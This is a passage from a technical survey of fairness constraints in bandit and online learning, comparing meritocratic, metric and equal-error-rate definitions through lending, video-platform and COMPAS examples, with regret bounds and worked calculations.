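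The lender has to give two neighbours equal chances until it has almost ruled out a tie. If it favoured one sooner, it would break the rule too often across the possible ladders, and a δ-fair method must work for all of them. Every population has a neighbour it might equal, so all k keep a chance of 1/k. The possible qualities of a population are only 1/(3k) apart, and telling them apart takes on the order of k² loans to it. Each population gets one loan in k, so this takes on the order of k³ rounds. Until then, with ten populations, the lender earns about 0.53 per round when it could earn about 0.68.

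The ladder is a worst case, in which small differences between many populations cause a long delay. In the five-applicant example, the gap between 0.50 and 0.70 broke the chain at once. Fairness will delay a lender much less if its populations differ clearly.

### Knowing which answers are settled

When applicants have features, one interval per population is not enough, because the lender has to judge whether its past loans are enough to determine each applicant's quality. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) had defined a kind of learning that does this, called *KWIK* after the title.

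A KWIK learner receives one case at a time and must either predict the answer to within a margin ε or reply "I don't know". It sees an outcome only after replying "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction it makes must be accurate to within ε. The *KWIK bound* is the largest number of times it may have to reply "I don't know", whatever order the cases arrive in. KWIK learning also assumes realizability.

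Li and colleagues give the example of a bar with n regular customers. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless a certain peacemaker is there too. The owner doesn't know who either of them is, but wants to predict from the guest list whether there will be a fight. The owner can list all n(n − 1) possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, predict only when every remaining pair implies the same outcome, and otherwise say "I don't know". Each time the owner says this, what happens that night rules out at least one pair. With ten customers, the owner says it fewer than 90 times, although there are 1,024 possible guest lists.

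Joseph and colleagues show how to turn any KWIK learner into a fair lender. They give each population its own learner. If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender chooses among all k applicants with equal chances. If they all make predictions, the lender puts an interval around each prediction and uses chaining as before. A learner that outputs "I don't know" observes an outcome only when the lender chooses its population's applicant, which happens one time in k. A KWIK bound of m can therefore mean about km rounds of equal chances for one population, or k²m for all of them.

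A fair lender can also be used to build a KWIK learner. The learner pairs an applicant of unknown quality with a dummy applicant, sets the dummy's quality to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and checks whom the lender would favour at each setting. Suppose the lender favours the real applicant when the dummy is at 0.6 or below, and the dummy when it is at 0.7 or above. A fair lender favours only the better of two applicants, so the unknown quality must lie between 0.6 and 0.7.

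If the lender gives the applicant and the dummy equal chances at two or more settings, the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know" and actually runs the lender at one of those settings. The dummy cannot match the applicant's quality at both settings, so the lender loses something on average by choosing between applicant and dummy at random. A fair lender with low regret cannot have many such losses, which limits how often the KWIK learner outputs "I don't know".

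The regret of fair learning is therefore within polynomial factors of the KWIK bound, so the two problems are about equally hard. A lender can learn fairly from a reasonable amount of data only if it can also learn, from a reasonable amount of data, to recognise which applicants it already has enough data to judge.

### Linear quality, where the cost is moderate

If quality is a linear function of d features, a KWIK learner needs on the order of d³/ε⁴ "I don't know" replies, up to logarithms. The conversion gives a fair lender with regret of order T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5), plus a term of order k³. This bound is polynomial in the number of features and the number of populations, but it becomes useful only after about d³k⁶ rounds, which is 125,000 for two features and five populations, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the sequel, Joseph and colleagues analysed the linear case directly and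 reduced the bound to order dk²√T, which becomes useful after about 2,500 rounds for the same number of features and populations.

Fairness adds even less regret under more favourable assumptions. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) considers a platform that chooses which creator's video to show each viewer. It assumes that viewers arrive at random, that near-ties between creators are rare, and that each creator is clearly the best choice for some share of viewers. When quality is linear, the best achievable worst-case regret over T rounds grows as log² T with fairness and as log T without it. Over a million rounds, regret is therefore about 14 times as large with fairness, ignoring constants. The extra regret comes from viewers for whom two creators are too close to call, because a fair platform has to keep choosing at random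 where an unfair one could follow its best guess.

Zhang and Wang also show that low regret does not guarantee fairness. Someone who tampers with a small amount of the reward data can make the platform treat creators unfairly in a constant share of rounds without making its regret grow any faster. Choosing wrongly between two nearly equal creators reduces the platform's reward only slightly, but the creator who is passed over may lose a large part of their audience.

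### Conjunctions, where the cost is exponential

Now suppose that each applicant has d yes-or-no features and repays if and only if they have every feature on some unknown list. Such a rule is called a *conjunction*. For example, people might repay only if they have a college degree, a clean driving history and no previous default, and always repay if they have all three. Quality is then always 0 or 1 and equals the true label, so there is no noise. The lender's assumption about the form of the labels is also exactly right.

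An unfair lender can learn conjunctions easily with ConjunctionBandit, an algorithm Joseph and colleagues describe. It keeps a list of possibly necessary features for each population, starting with all d. It lends only to someone who has everything on their population's list. If nobody does, it picks an applicant at random, and if that person repays, it crosses off every feature they lacked. It can shorten each list at most d times, and doing so takes about k attempts on average each time, so its total regret is of order k²d.

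To see why this is unfair, suppose that in two populations, repayment depends only on having no previous default. The lender has already cut the first population's list down to that feature, but the second population's list still includes the degree and the driving history. One applicant arrives from each population. Neither has a degree or a previous default, so both would repay. The lender always chooses the applicant from the first population. It has no regret, since it had only one loan to give and the borrower repaid it. As long as acceptable applicants keep arriving from the first population, the lender never corrects the second list.

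A fair lender has to give such applicants equal chances, and may have to keep doing so for exponentially long. Suppose the second population always sends someone with all d features, who will repay whatever the list is. The first population sends every other combination of features once, starting with the fewest features. In that population all d features are necessary for repayment, so none of these applicants would repay, and the lender should choose the second population every time.

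It cannot do so fairly, because each new applicant from the first population might also repay. Every earlier applicant lacked at least one feature that this one has. If the list consisted of exactly this applicant's features, the applicant would repay. If it contained all d features, the applicant would default. Both lists fit everything the lender has seen, so the lender has to toss a coin.

There are 2^d − 1 such applicants, and the lender loses half a loan on average with each. With 20 features, that means over a million coin tosses and an average of more than 500,000 lost loans. By comparison, k²d is only 80 for two populations and 20 features. Joseph and colleagues prove the general result using the connection to KWIK learning. A KWIK learner for conjunctions may have to reply "I don't know" 2^d − 1 times, so every δ-fair lender has a worst-case regret of order 2^d, provided that δ is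 below 1/(2T). This limit prevents the lender from using its permitted probability of unfairness to guess.

This difference comes entirely from the requirement to treat equally qualified people equally. ConjunctionBandit never favours a worse applicant over a better one, because everyone it prefers has a quality of 1. It breaks the rule only by favouring one person over another when both would repay. Joseph and colleagues note that their lower bounds also apply to a weaker rule that requires only equal chances for equal quality. They describe this weaker rule as a special case of the similarity rule of Dwork and colleagues.

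Real applicants would not arrive in such an unhelpful order, and the bound doesn't establish how long a fair lender would take with ordinary ones. But fair learning can take exponential time in other settings too. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues (2016) studied a learner whose actions change the situations it will face later. To come close to the best policy, a fair learner needs time exponential in the number of possible situations. They also found an algorithm that satisfies an approximate version of fairness and takes only polynomial time.

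A correct assumption about the form of the labels may therefore not be enough for fair learning. Conjunctions are easy to learn in the ordinary sense. Li and colleagues note that a learner with d features can answer "no" whenever it is unsure and make at most d + 1 mistakes, or 21 with 20 features. But every mistake is a false negative, so the lender refuses up to 21 people who would have repaid while accepting others who would also have repaid.

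## Weakly meritocratic fairness between any two individuals (from 2016)

In each round of the 2016 bandit model, the lender receives exactly one applicant from each population and makes exactly one loan. A real lender may get twelve applicants from one population and none from another, and can often lend to everyone who qualifies. The sequel, *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (later published as *Meritocratic Fairness for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*; Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2018), drops both restrictions. Up to k applicants arrive in each round, in any mix, and the lender may select one of them, a fixed number m, or as many as it likes.

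### The definition

Each applicant has d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and a quality that is a weighted sum of them:

⟨β, x⟩ = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β_d x_d

The weights β are the same for everyone, and the lender doesn't know them. Let π(x) be the chance that applicant x is among those the lender selects in a given round. The lender's method is *weakly meritocratic* if, whatever the weights are, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the following holds in every round, for every two applicants x and x' in that round:

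if ⟨β, x⟩ ≥ ⟨β, x'⟩, then π(x) ≥ π(x')

As before, two applicants of equal quality must have equal chances.

"Weakly" means that a better applicant need not have a better chance. Suppose three applicants have qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, and the lender has one loan. It may give the first applicant the loan for certain, give all three a chance of one third, or do anything in between, such as 50%, 25% and 25%. It cannot give them chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, because the last two applicants are equally good. It also cannot give them 30%, 35% and 35%, because the best applicant would then have the lowest chance.

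Liu and colleagues had criticised the 2016 rule for this permissiveness. Joseph and colleagues accept that the rule is necessary for fairness but not sufficient. They point out that designing an algorithm to satisfy such a minimal rule is a modest achievement, but a proof that even this rule reduces performance also applies to every stricter one.

*Rawlsian Fairness for Machine Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the paper, presented the rule as a formal version of the philosopher John Rawls's principle of "fair equality of opportunity". Rawls held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects wherever they started in society. The match is imperfect because quality in the model is the reward the lender expects, and an applicant's chance of repaying may depend on how rich their parents are. The published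 version drops Rawls from the title and states that the rule does not promise to correct past inequities or biased data.

### Every person in a cell of their own

Joseph and colleagues also allow a narrower rule, which divides the possible feature combinations into cells (a *partition*) and compares only people from different cells. If the cells are north and south of the river, the lender with the eight applicants from the first example must respect the order of quality between Ana and Eva, who live on opposite sides, but may favour Ben over Ana, who lives on the same side as him, even if she is better. The rule then covers 16 of the 28 possible pairs. A still narrower version covers only pairs in which the better applicant comes from a group chosen for protection.

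The other extreme is the *singleton partition*, in which every cell contains a single combination of features. Any two applicants with different features are in different cells, so the rule covers all 28 pairs. Joseph and colleagues call this the most stringent choice. A method that satisfies the rule for every pair also satisfies it for the pairs in any other partition, so it is fair between north and south, men and women, and groups that nobody has thought of. The lender doesn't need to know who belongs to which group. Two applicants with identical features share a cell, but they have the same quality under the model, and the algorithms below give them equal chances.

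### One set of weights for everyone

The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that expected quality is exactly linear in the features, with the same weights for everyone. The unpredictable part of each outcome must also average zero and be *sub-Gaussian*, meaning that large deviations are at least as rare as under a bell curve. If the outcome is 1 for repayment and 0 for default, the sub-Gaussian condition holds automatically, but the linearity assumption could still fail.

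Linearity allows the lender to judge people unlike anyone it has lent to. Suppose it uses two features, steadiness of income and savings, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It has made 9,999 loans to people with a perfectly steady income and no savings, (1, 0), and 2,499 to people with full savings and no steady income, (0, 1). It estimates the weights by *ridge regression*, which finds the weights that best fit past outcomes, with a small penalty for large weights. The estimates are 0.5 for income and 0.4 for savings. A new applicant has features (0.6, 0.8), a mixture the lender has never seen. The applicant's estimated quality is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.62.

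The confidence interval around this estimate extends in each direction by the product of two factors. The first measures how much past data bears on this applicant. Here it is

√( x₁²/(n₁ + 1) + x₂²/(n₂ + 1) )

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of past loans of each kind, and the added 1s come from the penalty in the regression. For the new applicant, this is √(0.36/10,000 + 0.64/2,500), or about 0.017. The second factor is the same for everyone and bounds how far the estimated weights as a whole could be from the true ones. In round t, with a penalty of 1, it is

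√( 2d ln((1 + t)/δ) ) + 1

With d = 2, δ = 0.05 and t = 12,499, this comes to about 8.05, so the interval extends about 0.14 each way, from 0.48 to 0.76. It would extend 0.08 each way for someone with a steady income and no savings, and 0.16 for someone with savings and no steady income, because the lender has less data about the second group.

The calculation is reliable only if true quality is linear in the features. Suppose savings matter less for people who also have a steady income, so that true quality is 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.5x₁x₂. The last term is zero for everyone who has borrowed so far, so the lender's records would be the same. But the new applicant's true quality would be 0.38, well outside the interval. More loans to the same two kinds of people would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

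Different groups may also need different weights. Joseph and colleagues give the example of a college degree, which might predict repayment well in general but poorly among people who grew up with little money. A lender that used the same weights for everyone could then reject creditworthy people from that group because they had not gone to college. The single-weight model can handle this by giving each population its own copy of every feature, set to zero for everyone else, so two features and five populations become ten features. But the lender must then know which population each person belongs to, which the singleton partition was supposed to make unnecessary.

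### Choosing one person, several or any number

Joseph and colleagues call their family of algorithms RidgeFair. In each round, RidgeFair computes an interval for every applicant and groups applicants into chains of overlapping intervals, as FairBandits did. It then ranks each chain by the highest upper end among its intervals.

If the lender has m loans, it accepts whole chains in order while they fit. When it reaches a chain that is too long, it distributes the remaining loans at random within that chain. If there is no limit on loans, quality must be measured so that zero means breaking even, and the lender accepts everyone whose interval extends above zero, along with everyone chained to them. The table applies these rules to the five applicants from the earlier example and assumes that a loan breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.45.

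| Applicant | Interval for chance of repayment | Chance with one loan | Chance with three loans | Chance with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 to 0.40 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

With no limit, the lender accepts applicant 3, who might be just above the break-even point. Applicants 1 and 2 are chained to applicant 3, so the lender accepts them too, even though applicant 1 is almost certain to be a bad risk. In return, with high probability the lender never rejects anyone whose expected quality is positive. It also needs no lottery, because it accepts or rejects each chain as a whole.

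Up to logarithmic factors, RidgeFair's regret over T rounds is of order dk√T when it selects one person, dkm√T when it selects m, and dk²√T when it may select any number. The factor of k arises because the lender can lose as much as the combined width of all the intervals in a chain but gets data only on the people it selects.

The next table compares this bound with others for selecting one person. For two features and five applicants, it gives the number of rounds after which each bound becomes useful, ignoring constants and logarithms.

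| Method | Weights | Order of regret | Rounds until useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion from a KWIK learner (2016) | separate for each population | T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5) | 125,000 |
| RidgeFair with a copy of the features for each population | separate for each population | dk²√T | 2,500 |
| RidgeFair in the "Rawlsian" version | separate for each population | d√(k³T) | 500 |
| RidgeFair | the same for everyone | dk√T | 100 |

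Most of the improvement in the last row comes from assuming shared weights, since every loan then provides information about every applicant. For separate weights, Joseph and colleagues calculated that fairness multiplies the best achievable bound by a factor between k and k√d. They also showed that no fair algorithm could improve on how the "Rawlsian" bound depends on k and T, except by logarithmic factors.

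### Counting the people a standard method mistreats

To measure how often a learner that ignores the rule breaks it, Joseph and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with ten applicants each. Every applicant had two features drawn evenly between −1 and 1, and the two weights came from the same range. The noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, which is large compared with the differences in quality. The learner was a version of UCB that selected everyone whose interval extended above zero. They counted an applicant as *mistreated* if the learner rejected them while selecting someone of lower expected quality in the same round.

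Over 100 runs, UCB mistreated an average of nearly 400 people per run, or about 4 in every 1,000 applicants. The fair version of the algorithm performed as guaranteed.

An ideal lender would also have rejected most of these 400 people. UCB rejects someone only if their whole interval is at or below zero, so as long as the intervals are correct, everyone it rejects has a quality of zero or less. These people were mistreated because the learner accepted someone even worse, whose quality it had estimated less precisely. In the example above, UCB would accept applicant 3 and reject applicant 2. If applicant 3's true chance of repayment were 0.36 and applicant 2's were 0.39, applicant 2 would be mistreated, even though neither loan would break even.

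Joseph and colleagues then looked at whom this harms. In a second simulation, only the first feature affected quality. For a majority of 80% to 95% of applicants, the two features were always equal, while for the rest they were independent. Over the first 25 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs, UCB was significantly more likely to mistreat members of the majority. If nearly all the data comes from people whose features are equal, the learner cannot separate the effects of the two features, so its predictions for anyone whose features differ are uncertain. UCB favours those people because their intervals are wide.

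The majority in a dataset may be a disadvantaged group, so the result may be less reassuring for minorities than it seems. Joseph and colleagues mention criminal sentencing, where a group that has suffered discrimination may make up most of the records. The simulation was built to produce the effect, so it shows that a learner designed without prejudice can mistreat one group more than another, but not how common this is.

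The "Rawlsian" version also simulated how much extra regret fairness causes when each population has its own weights. After 1,000 rounds, the fair algorithm's extra regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of populations, which is slower than the theory allows. It levelled off once there were so many populations that chaining made the lender choose almost at random. When the populations' weights were further apart, the lender could tell the populations apart sooner, so it took more populations for the extra regret to level off.

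### Infinitely many choices

The regret of RidgeFair grows with k, so its guarantee becomes useless when there are very many options. Suppose the lender could invite applicants with any combination of features within some range, instead of waiting for people to apply. Joseph and colleagues study this case with a *convex* set of options, which contains every point on the straight line between any two of its points. The rule now compares probability densities, since any single point has a probability of zero.

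If the set is a polygon, a linear quality function reaches its maximum at a corner. Their algorithm, FairGap, therefore chooses uniformly at random from the entire set until the intervals for the two best corners no longer overlap, then always chooses the best corner. Both stages are fair. The regret is at most of order log(T)/Δ², where Δ is the difference in quality between the best and second-best corners.

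Some dependence on the gap is unavoidable. In the proof, the options are the points in a square, with both coordinates running from −1 to 1. The first weight is 1, and the second is between −ε and ε. Two points with the same first coordinate must have equal density, because the sign of the second weight determines which is better, and that weight is as likely to be positive as negative. The lender also can't rank a point against another that is slightly to the left and much higher up, because the second weight may or may not be large enough to make up for the smaller first coordinate. Alternating between these vertical and diagonal steps connects any two points in the square, so all points must have equal density.

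The lender has to keep choosing at random until it learns something about the second weight. In the proof, each outcome has at most a 2ε chance of being informative, so with ε = 0.01 the lender waits at least 50 rounds on average. It loses about 1 in each round, because random points in the square have an average quality of zero. A learner without the rule could pick a point on the right-hand edge and lose almost nothing.

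Fair learning is impossible on a circle. Suppose the options are the points on a circle of radius 1, and the weights are also a point on it. The best option is then the point equal to the weights. The circle has no corners, and no gap separates the best option from the rest, because points arbitrarily close to it are almost as good. After any number of rounds, the weights that fit the data form an arc. The lender can't confidently rank certain points within the arc, so it must treat them equally. The same argument extends this group of points beyond each end of the arc by a quarter of the arc's length, then by another quarter, until the lender must treat every point on the circle equally. More data shortens the arc and therefore the steps, but a finite number of steps still covers the circle.

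With probability at least 1 − 4δ, a fair lender must therefore choose at random forever. It earns zero on average when it could earn 1, and its regret grows in proportion to T. This happens even though quality is exactly linear and the lender knows this.

FairGap also requires a perfectly even random choice from the set, which a computer can only approximate in reasonable time. Joseph and colleagues therefore define an approximate version of the rule, in which the lender's probabilities must be within a small distance of fair ones. A modified FairGap satisfies this version efficiently if the set meets some further conditions.

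### Merit relative to one's own group

All these results compare people's expected quality directly. In *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022), Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues argue that this can be unfair when groups' qualities are not comparable. For example, one group may have had less money for training, or a university may be comparing researchers from fields with very different citation counts. Grazzi and colleagues replace quality with *relative rank*, the share of a candidate's own group whose quality is no higher than theirs, and require the employer to choose the candidate with the highest relative rank.

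Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 in group A and from 0.5 to 1 in group B. A candidate from A with a quality of 0.80 has a rank of 0.80 within that group, while a candidate from B with a quality of 0.85 has a rank of 0.70. The relative rule selects the candidate from A, but weakly meritocratic fairness forbids this because the candidate from B is better. Choosing between the two rules, like choosing between adjusted and unadjusted distances, requires someone to decide whether the difference between the groups reflects an injustice.

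Relative rank is harder to learn than quality, because the employer must estimate the distribution of quality in each group as well as the weights. Grazzi and colleagues do not require fairness from the first round, which would be impossible here. Their algorithm uses the first half of the past rounds to estimate the weights and the second half to estimate the distributions, then picks whoever seems to rank highest. With K candidates per round, one from each group, the total shortfall in rank is of order K³ + √(dT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that candidates from different groups are independent of each other and that quality varies continuously. Under these assumptions, the algorithm selects each group equally often on average, so it gathers data on all of them without deliberately exploring.

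The researchers tested the algorithm on US census data with ten candidates per round from the six largest ethnic groups. It selected about the same percentage of candidates from each group, while two standard algorithms selected smaller percentages from four of the six. They measured each person's "quality" by a linear estimate of income computed beforehand, so the assumption of linearity was true by construction.

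### Fairness in every context, with less structure

Zhang and Wang keep the comparison of qualities but strengthen the guarantee. They require fairness for every viewer who could arrive on their video platform, whereas Joseph and colleagues require it only among the applicants who actually arrive. With high probability, the platform's probabilities must respect the order of quality for all possible viewers in all rounds at once, including kinds of viewer who rarely or never arrive.

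They prove this for linear quality and for *smooth* quality, which can follow any curve that changes gradually enough. The table lists the assumptions they make to prove it.

| Assumption | Joseph and colleagues | Zhang and Wang, linear | Zhang and Wang, smooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of quality | linear, one set of weights | linear, separate weights for each option | smooth, a separate function for each option |
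| Options | may change every round | fixed | fixed |
| Features | any sequence | random draws from one distribution | random draws, with no possible region too rare or too common |
| Near-ties | no limit | rare | limited |
| Each option | may never be the best | clearly best for some share of viewers | best somewhere, in a region of regular shape |

The smooth version therefore relaxes the linearity assumption but makes the others stricter. Unlike shared weights, it would not help a lender judge a new applicant. Its "options" are a fixed set of creators, and the platform learns about each one separately, so it would have no record for a creator who joined later.

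The regret also grows faster when quality is only assumed to be a smooth function of the features. Suppose the function has a smoothness of 2 and the chance of a near-tie shrinks in proportion to the gap in quality. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret over T rounds is then of order T^(1/3) with two features and T^(5/7) with ten. For a million rounds, these rates are about 100 and 19,000, respectively. Fairness accounts for almost none of this, since it adds only logarithmic factors.

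Fairness makes the algorithm more complicated once there are more than two creators. With two, finding out that one is not the best means that the other is, and an existing algorithm that ignores fairness already satisfies the rule. With three, the platform may know that two are not the best without knowing which of those two is better. If it stops showing one of them before the other, it favours the other without justification.

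The similarity rule of 2012 has a different effect on the same kind of problem. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a choice between two treatments, each with linear quality, and requires people with similar features to have similar chances of each. As with Ana, Ben and Carla, this can stop even a decision maker who knows the weights from always choosing the better treatment, because the chances have to change gradually across the boundary where the better treatment switches. With d ≥ 4 features, finding the best way to spread this change along the boundary takes longer than learning the weights. Even compared with the best policy that obeys the rule, regret is of order T^((d−2)/(d−1)), or T^(8/9) with ten features.

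### A different rule with the same name

Sharma, Jain and Dhamal (2026), in *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback*, use "meritocratic fairness" for a different rule, which makes each option's chance of selection proportional to its merit. They take the rule from *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits* (2021). If two applicants have merits of 0.9 and 0.6, this rule requires chances of 60% and 40%. The weakly meritocratic rule also allows 100% and 0%, or 50% and 50%.

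The most profitable policy, always choosing the best applicant, is therefore weakly meritocratic but violates proportionality, which requires that every applicant with some merit have a chance. Proportionality also depends on the scale of merit. Adding 1 to both scores leaves their order unchanged but changes the required chances from 60% and 40% to about 54% and 46%.

Sharma and colleagues apply the proportional rule to teams, such as a set of social media users whom an advertiser pays to spread a message. The advertiser sees only the team's total result, so it has to work out what each member contributed. Their measure of merit, the *K-Shapley value*, is the average amount a person adds to teams of up to K members. In the worst case, the advertiser's total deviation from proportional chances must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and their algorithm matches this rate up to logarithmic factors.

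## The rule read as equal error rates for groups of one person (2017)

Weakly meritocratic fairness, the rule of Joseph and colleagues, ranks people by quality and isn't defined in terms of errors. Kearns and colleagues briefly linked it to error rates in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, first released in 2017. They wrote that in yes-or-no classification, one can view the rule as requiring equal false positive rates across *singleton subgroups*, which are groups of exactly one person. A footnote adds that the rule also requires equal false negative rates, and a false positive rate smaller than the *true positive rate*, the share of people with a positive true label whom the classifier accepts. The only randomness in these rates comes from the classifier.

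Kearns and colleagues attribute this demand to Joseph and colleagues. They cite the 2012 paper by Dwork and colleagues separately, for the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. The two ideas are easy to confuse because "individual fairness" usually means the 2012 rule, which does not equalise error rates in general, as the credit-score lottery showed.

Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, repeat this reading and say that under it, each person's risk of harm from the classifier's errors is no higher than anyone else's. Strictly, this is true only between people with the same true label, since nothing requires the false positive rate to equal the false negative rate.

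### From the order of merit to equal error rates

Kearns and colleagues give no proof, but a short one is enough. Suppose that a person's features settle whether they will repay. Their quality, or expected reward, is then simply their true label y(x), which is 0 or 1. The lender may accept any number of people, and accepts person x with probability p(x). The weakly meritocratic rule becomes

if y(x) ≥ y(x'), then p(x) ≥ p(x')

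Carla and Dev would both default, so each is at least as qualified as the other. The rule therefore applies in both directions: p(Carla) ≥ p(Dev) and p(Dev) ≥ p(Carla). Their chances must be equal. The same holds for any two people with label 0, so all of them share one chance of acceptance, a. By the same argument, everyone with label 1 shares one chance, b. Finally, Ana would repay and Carla would not, so Ana's chance must be at least as high as Carla's. Hence

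p(x) = a whenever y(x) = 0

p(x) = b whenever y(x) = 1

a ≤ b

Accepting someone who would default is a false positive, so every bad borrower has an individual false positive rate of a. Every good borrower has a true positive rate of b and a false negative rate of 1 − b. The three lines match the three demands in the remark and its footnote, except that the rule allows a and b to be equal, while the footnote requires the false positive rate to be "smaller".

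The argument also works in reverse. Suppose the three lines hold and one person is at least as qualified as another. If they have the same label, they have the same chance. If their labels differ, the first person has label 1 and the second has label 0, and b ≥ a. The lender does not favour the less qualified person in either case. The 2016 rule and the equal-error reading are therefore equivalent when labels are yes-or-no and determined by the features.

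If the lender chooses a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, then Ana, Ben, Eva and Farid each get a loan with probability 0.9, and Carla, Dev, Gita and Hugo each get one with probability 0.2. Every good borrower has a 10% chance of being wrongly refused. The lender makes 1.2 errors on average, compared with 3.2 under the credit-score lottery. A group's rate is the average of its members' rates, so every group that contains both kinds of borrower has a false positive rate of 0.2 and a false negative rate of 0.1. Equalised odds therefore holds between north and south, and between any other two such groups.

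The rule does not determine a and b. Refusing everyone (a = b = 0), accepting everyone (a = b = 1) and classifying everyone correctly (a = 0, b = 1) all satisfy it.

The equivalence fails if the features leave the outcome uncertain. Suppose Ana had a 90% chance of repaying and Ben a 60% chance, and both repaid. Ana's quality is higher, so the 2016 rule would let the lender give her a better chance of a loan. Equal error rates would forbid this, because both repaid. The 2017 reading therefore depends on taking "binary classification" to mean that each person has a settled label from the start.

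### The same demand as a similarity rule

Although the remark is not about metric fairness, one particular distance brings the two close together. Let the distance between two people be the difference between their true labels:

d(x, x') = |y(x) − y(x')|

The distance d(x, x') is 0 for two people with the same label and 1 for two people with different labels. The Lipschitz condition, |p(x) − p(x')| ≤ d(x, x'), therefore requires people with the same label to have equal chances. It doesn't constrain people with different labels, because any two probabilities differ by at most 1. All bad borrowers must then have a single chance a and all good borrowers a single chance b, as before, but the condition doesn't restrict which is larger.

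A lender could therefore give every defaulter a 90% chance of a loan and every repayer a 20% chance and still satisfy metric fairness with this distance. Each person would face the same risk of error as everyone else with their label. Metric fairness doesn't require a ≤ b. That requirement comes from the idea of merit, because a distance measures how far apart two people are but not which of them is better.

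With this distance, metric fairness becomes the yes-or-no version of the weaker rule that Joseph and colleagues mentioned, which requires only equal chances for equal quality. They preferred the full rule because they thought it was a better-motivated account of fair treatment. The lender who favours defaulters illustrates why.

The label distance also removes the conflict with accuracy. With credit scores, a perfect classifier broke the condition, but it passes under the label distance, which puts Ana and Carla 1 apart. Dwork and colleagues hoped a regulator might publish the distance before the lender decides, but nobody could do that with the label distance because it depends on the labels the lender is trying to predict.

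The table compares the three definitions for a lender.

| | Metric fairness (2012) | Weakly meritocratic fairness (2016) | Equal individual error rates (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of comparison | a stated distance | expected reward | true labels |
| Two people who would both repay | chances may differ by at most their distance | equal chances if equally likely to repay; otherwise the likelier one may have the better chance | equal chances |
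| One who would repay and one who would default | chances may differ by at most their distance, in either direction | whoever was less likely to repay cannot have the better chance | the defaulter cannot have the better chance |
| Perfect classifier | passes only if every such pair is at distance 1 | passes if the features settle the labels | passes |
| Refusing everyone | passes | passes | passes |

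### Equal rates for groups, unequal chances for people

Equal individual error rates imply equalised odds for every group, but the reverse is false. In *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*, Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) show how large the difference can be by re-examining the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, along with their method, which sets two cut-offs per group and makes random decisions for scores between them. They call this method *fixed randomisation* because everyone between the two cut-offs has the same chance of a loan.

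To equalise the error rates of four racial groups, the method gave white applicants with scores from 25 to 50 a 50% chance of a loan, and black applicants with scores from 23.5 to 85 a 97.2% chance. Small and colleagues object that a white applicant with a score of 25 has the same chance as one with 49.5, despite being 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25, and metric fairness forbids such a jump.

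They also object that no white applicant has a 97.2% chance of acceptance and no black applicant has a 50% chance. They propose *equalised individual odds*, which requires any chance of acceptance that occurs in one group to occur at some score in every other group. They acknowledge that this condition is weak, since it doesn't specify who in each group should have which chance.

Their remedy replaces the flat middle section with a curve that rises from 0 at the lower cut-off to 1 at the upper one. They tried four shapes, from two joined straight lines to a fourth-degree polynomial, and searched for cut-offs at which the groups' error rates still matched. Accuracy hardly changed. Depending on the shape, a white applicant with a score of 49.5 became 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as one with a score of 25.

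The next table uses their cut-offs to calculate the risk of wrongful refusal for four people who would all repay and all have a score of 40.

| Race | Scores with random decisions, fixed method | Risk at a score of 40, fixed method | Risk at a score of 40, straight-line version |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 25 to 50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Black | 23.5 to 85 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Asian | 35.5 to 49 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
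| Hispanic | none (one cut-off at 30) | 0 | 0 |

Both methods make the groups' error rates almost identical, yet these four people face very different risks. The smoother curves do little to reduce those differences, because Small and colleagues never count two people of different races as similar. Their version of individual fairness therefore never compares the four.

The remedy also leaves out Hispanic applicants. The scores predicted repayment worst for them, so the method matched the other groups' error rates to theirs and left Hispanic applicants with a single cut-off. Their chance of a loan still jumps from 0 to 1 at a score of 30, so none of them has a 50% chance. By Small and colleagues' own definitions, the system as a whole satisfies neither individual fairness nor equalised individual odds.

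They repeated the exercise with COMPAS scores, equalising error rates across combinations of race and sex. Under fixed randomisation, a white man with a score of 38 had an 11.6% chance of being marked high-risk, and a black woman with the same score had a 93% chance. If neither would have reoffended, these are their individual false positive rates.

The smooth curves can make individual error rates less equal. Suppose the white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 would both repay. Fixed randomisation refuses each half the time. The straight-line version refuses the first about 81% of the time and the second about 11%. Small and colleagues count this as progress because they think an applicant more likely to repay should have a better chance of approval. Under the equal-error reading, all that matters is whether the two would in fact repay.

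### Whether a group's error rate is anyone's risk

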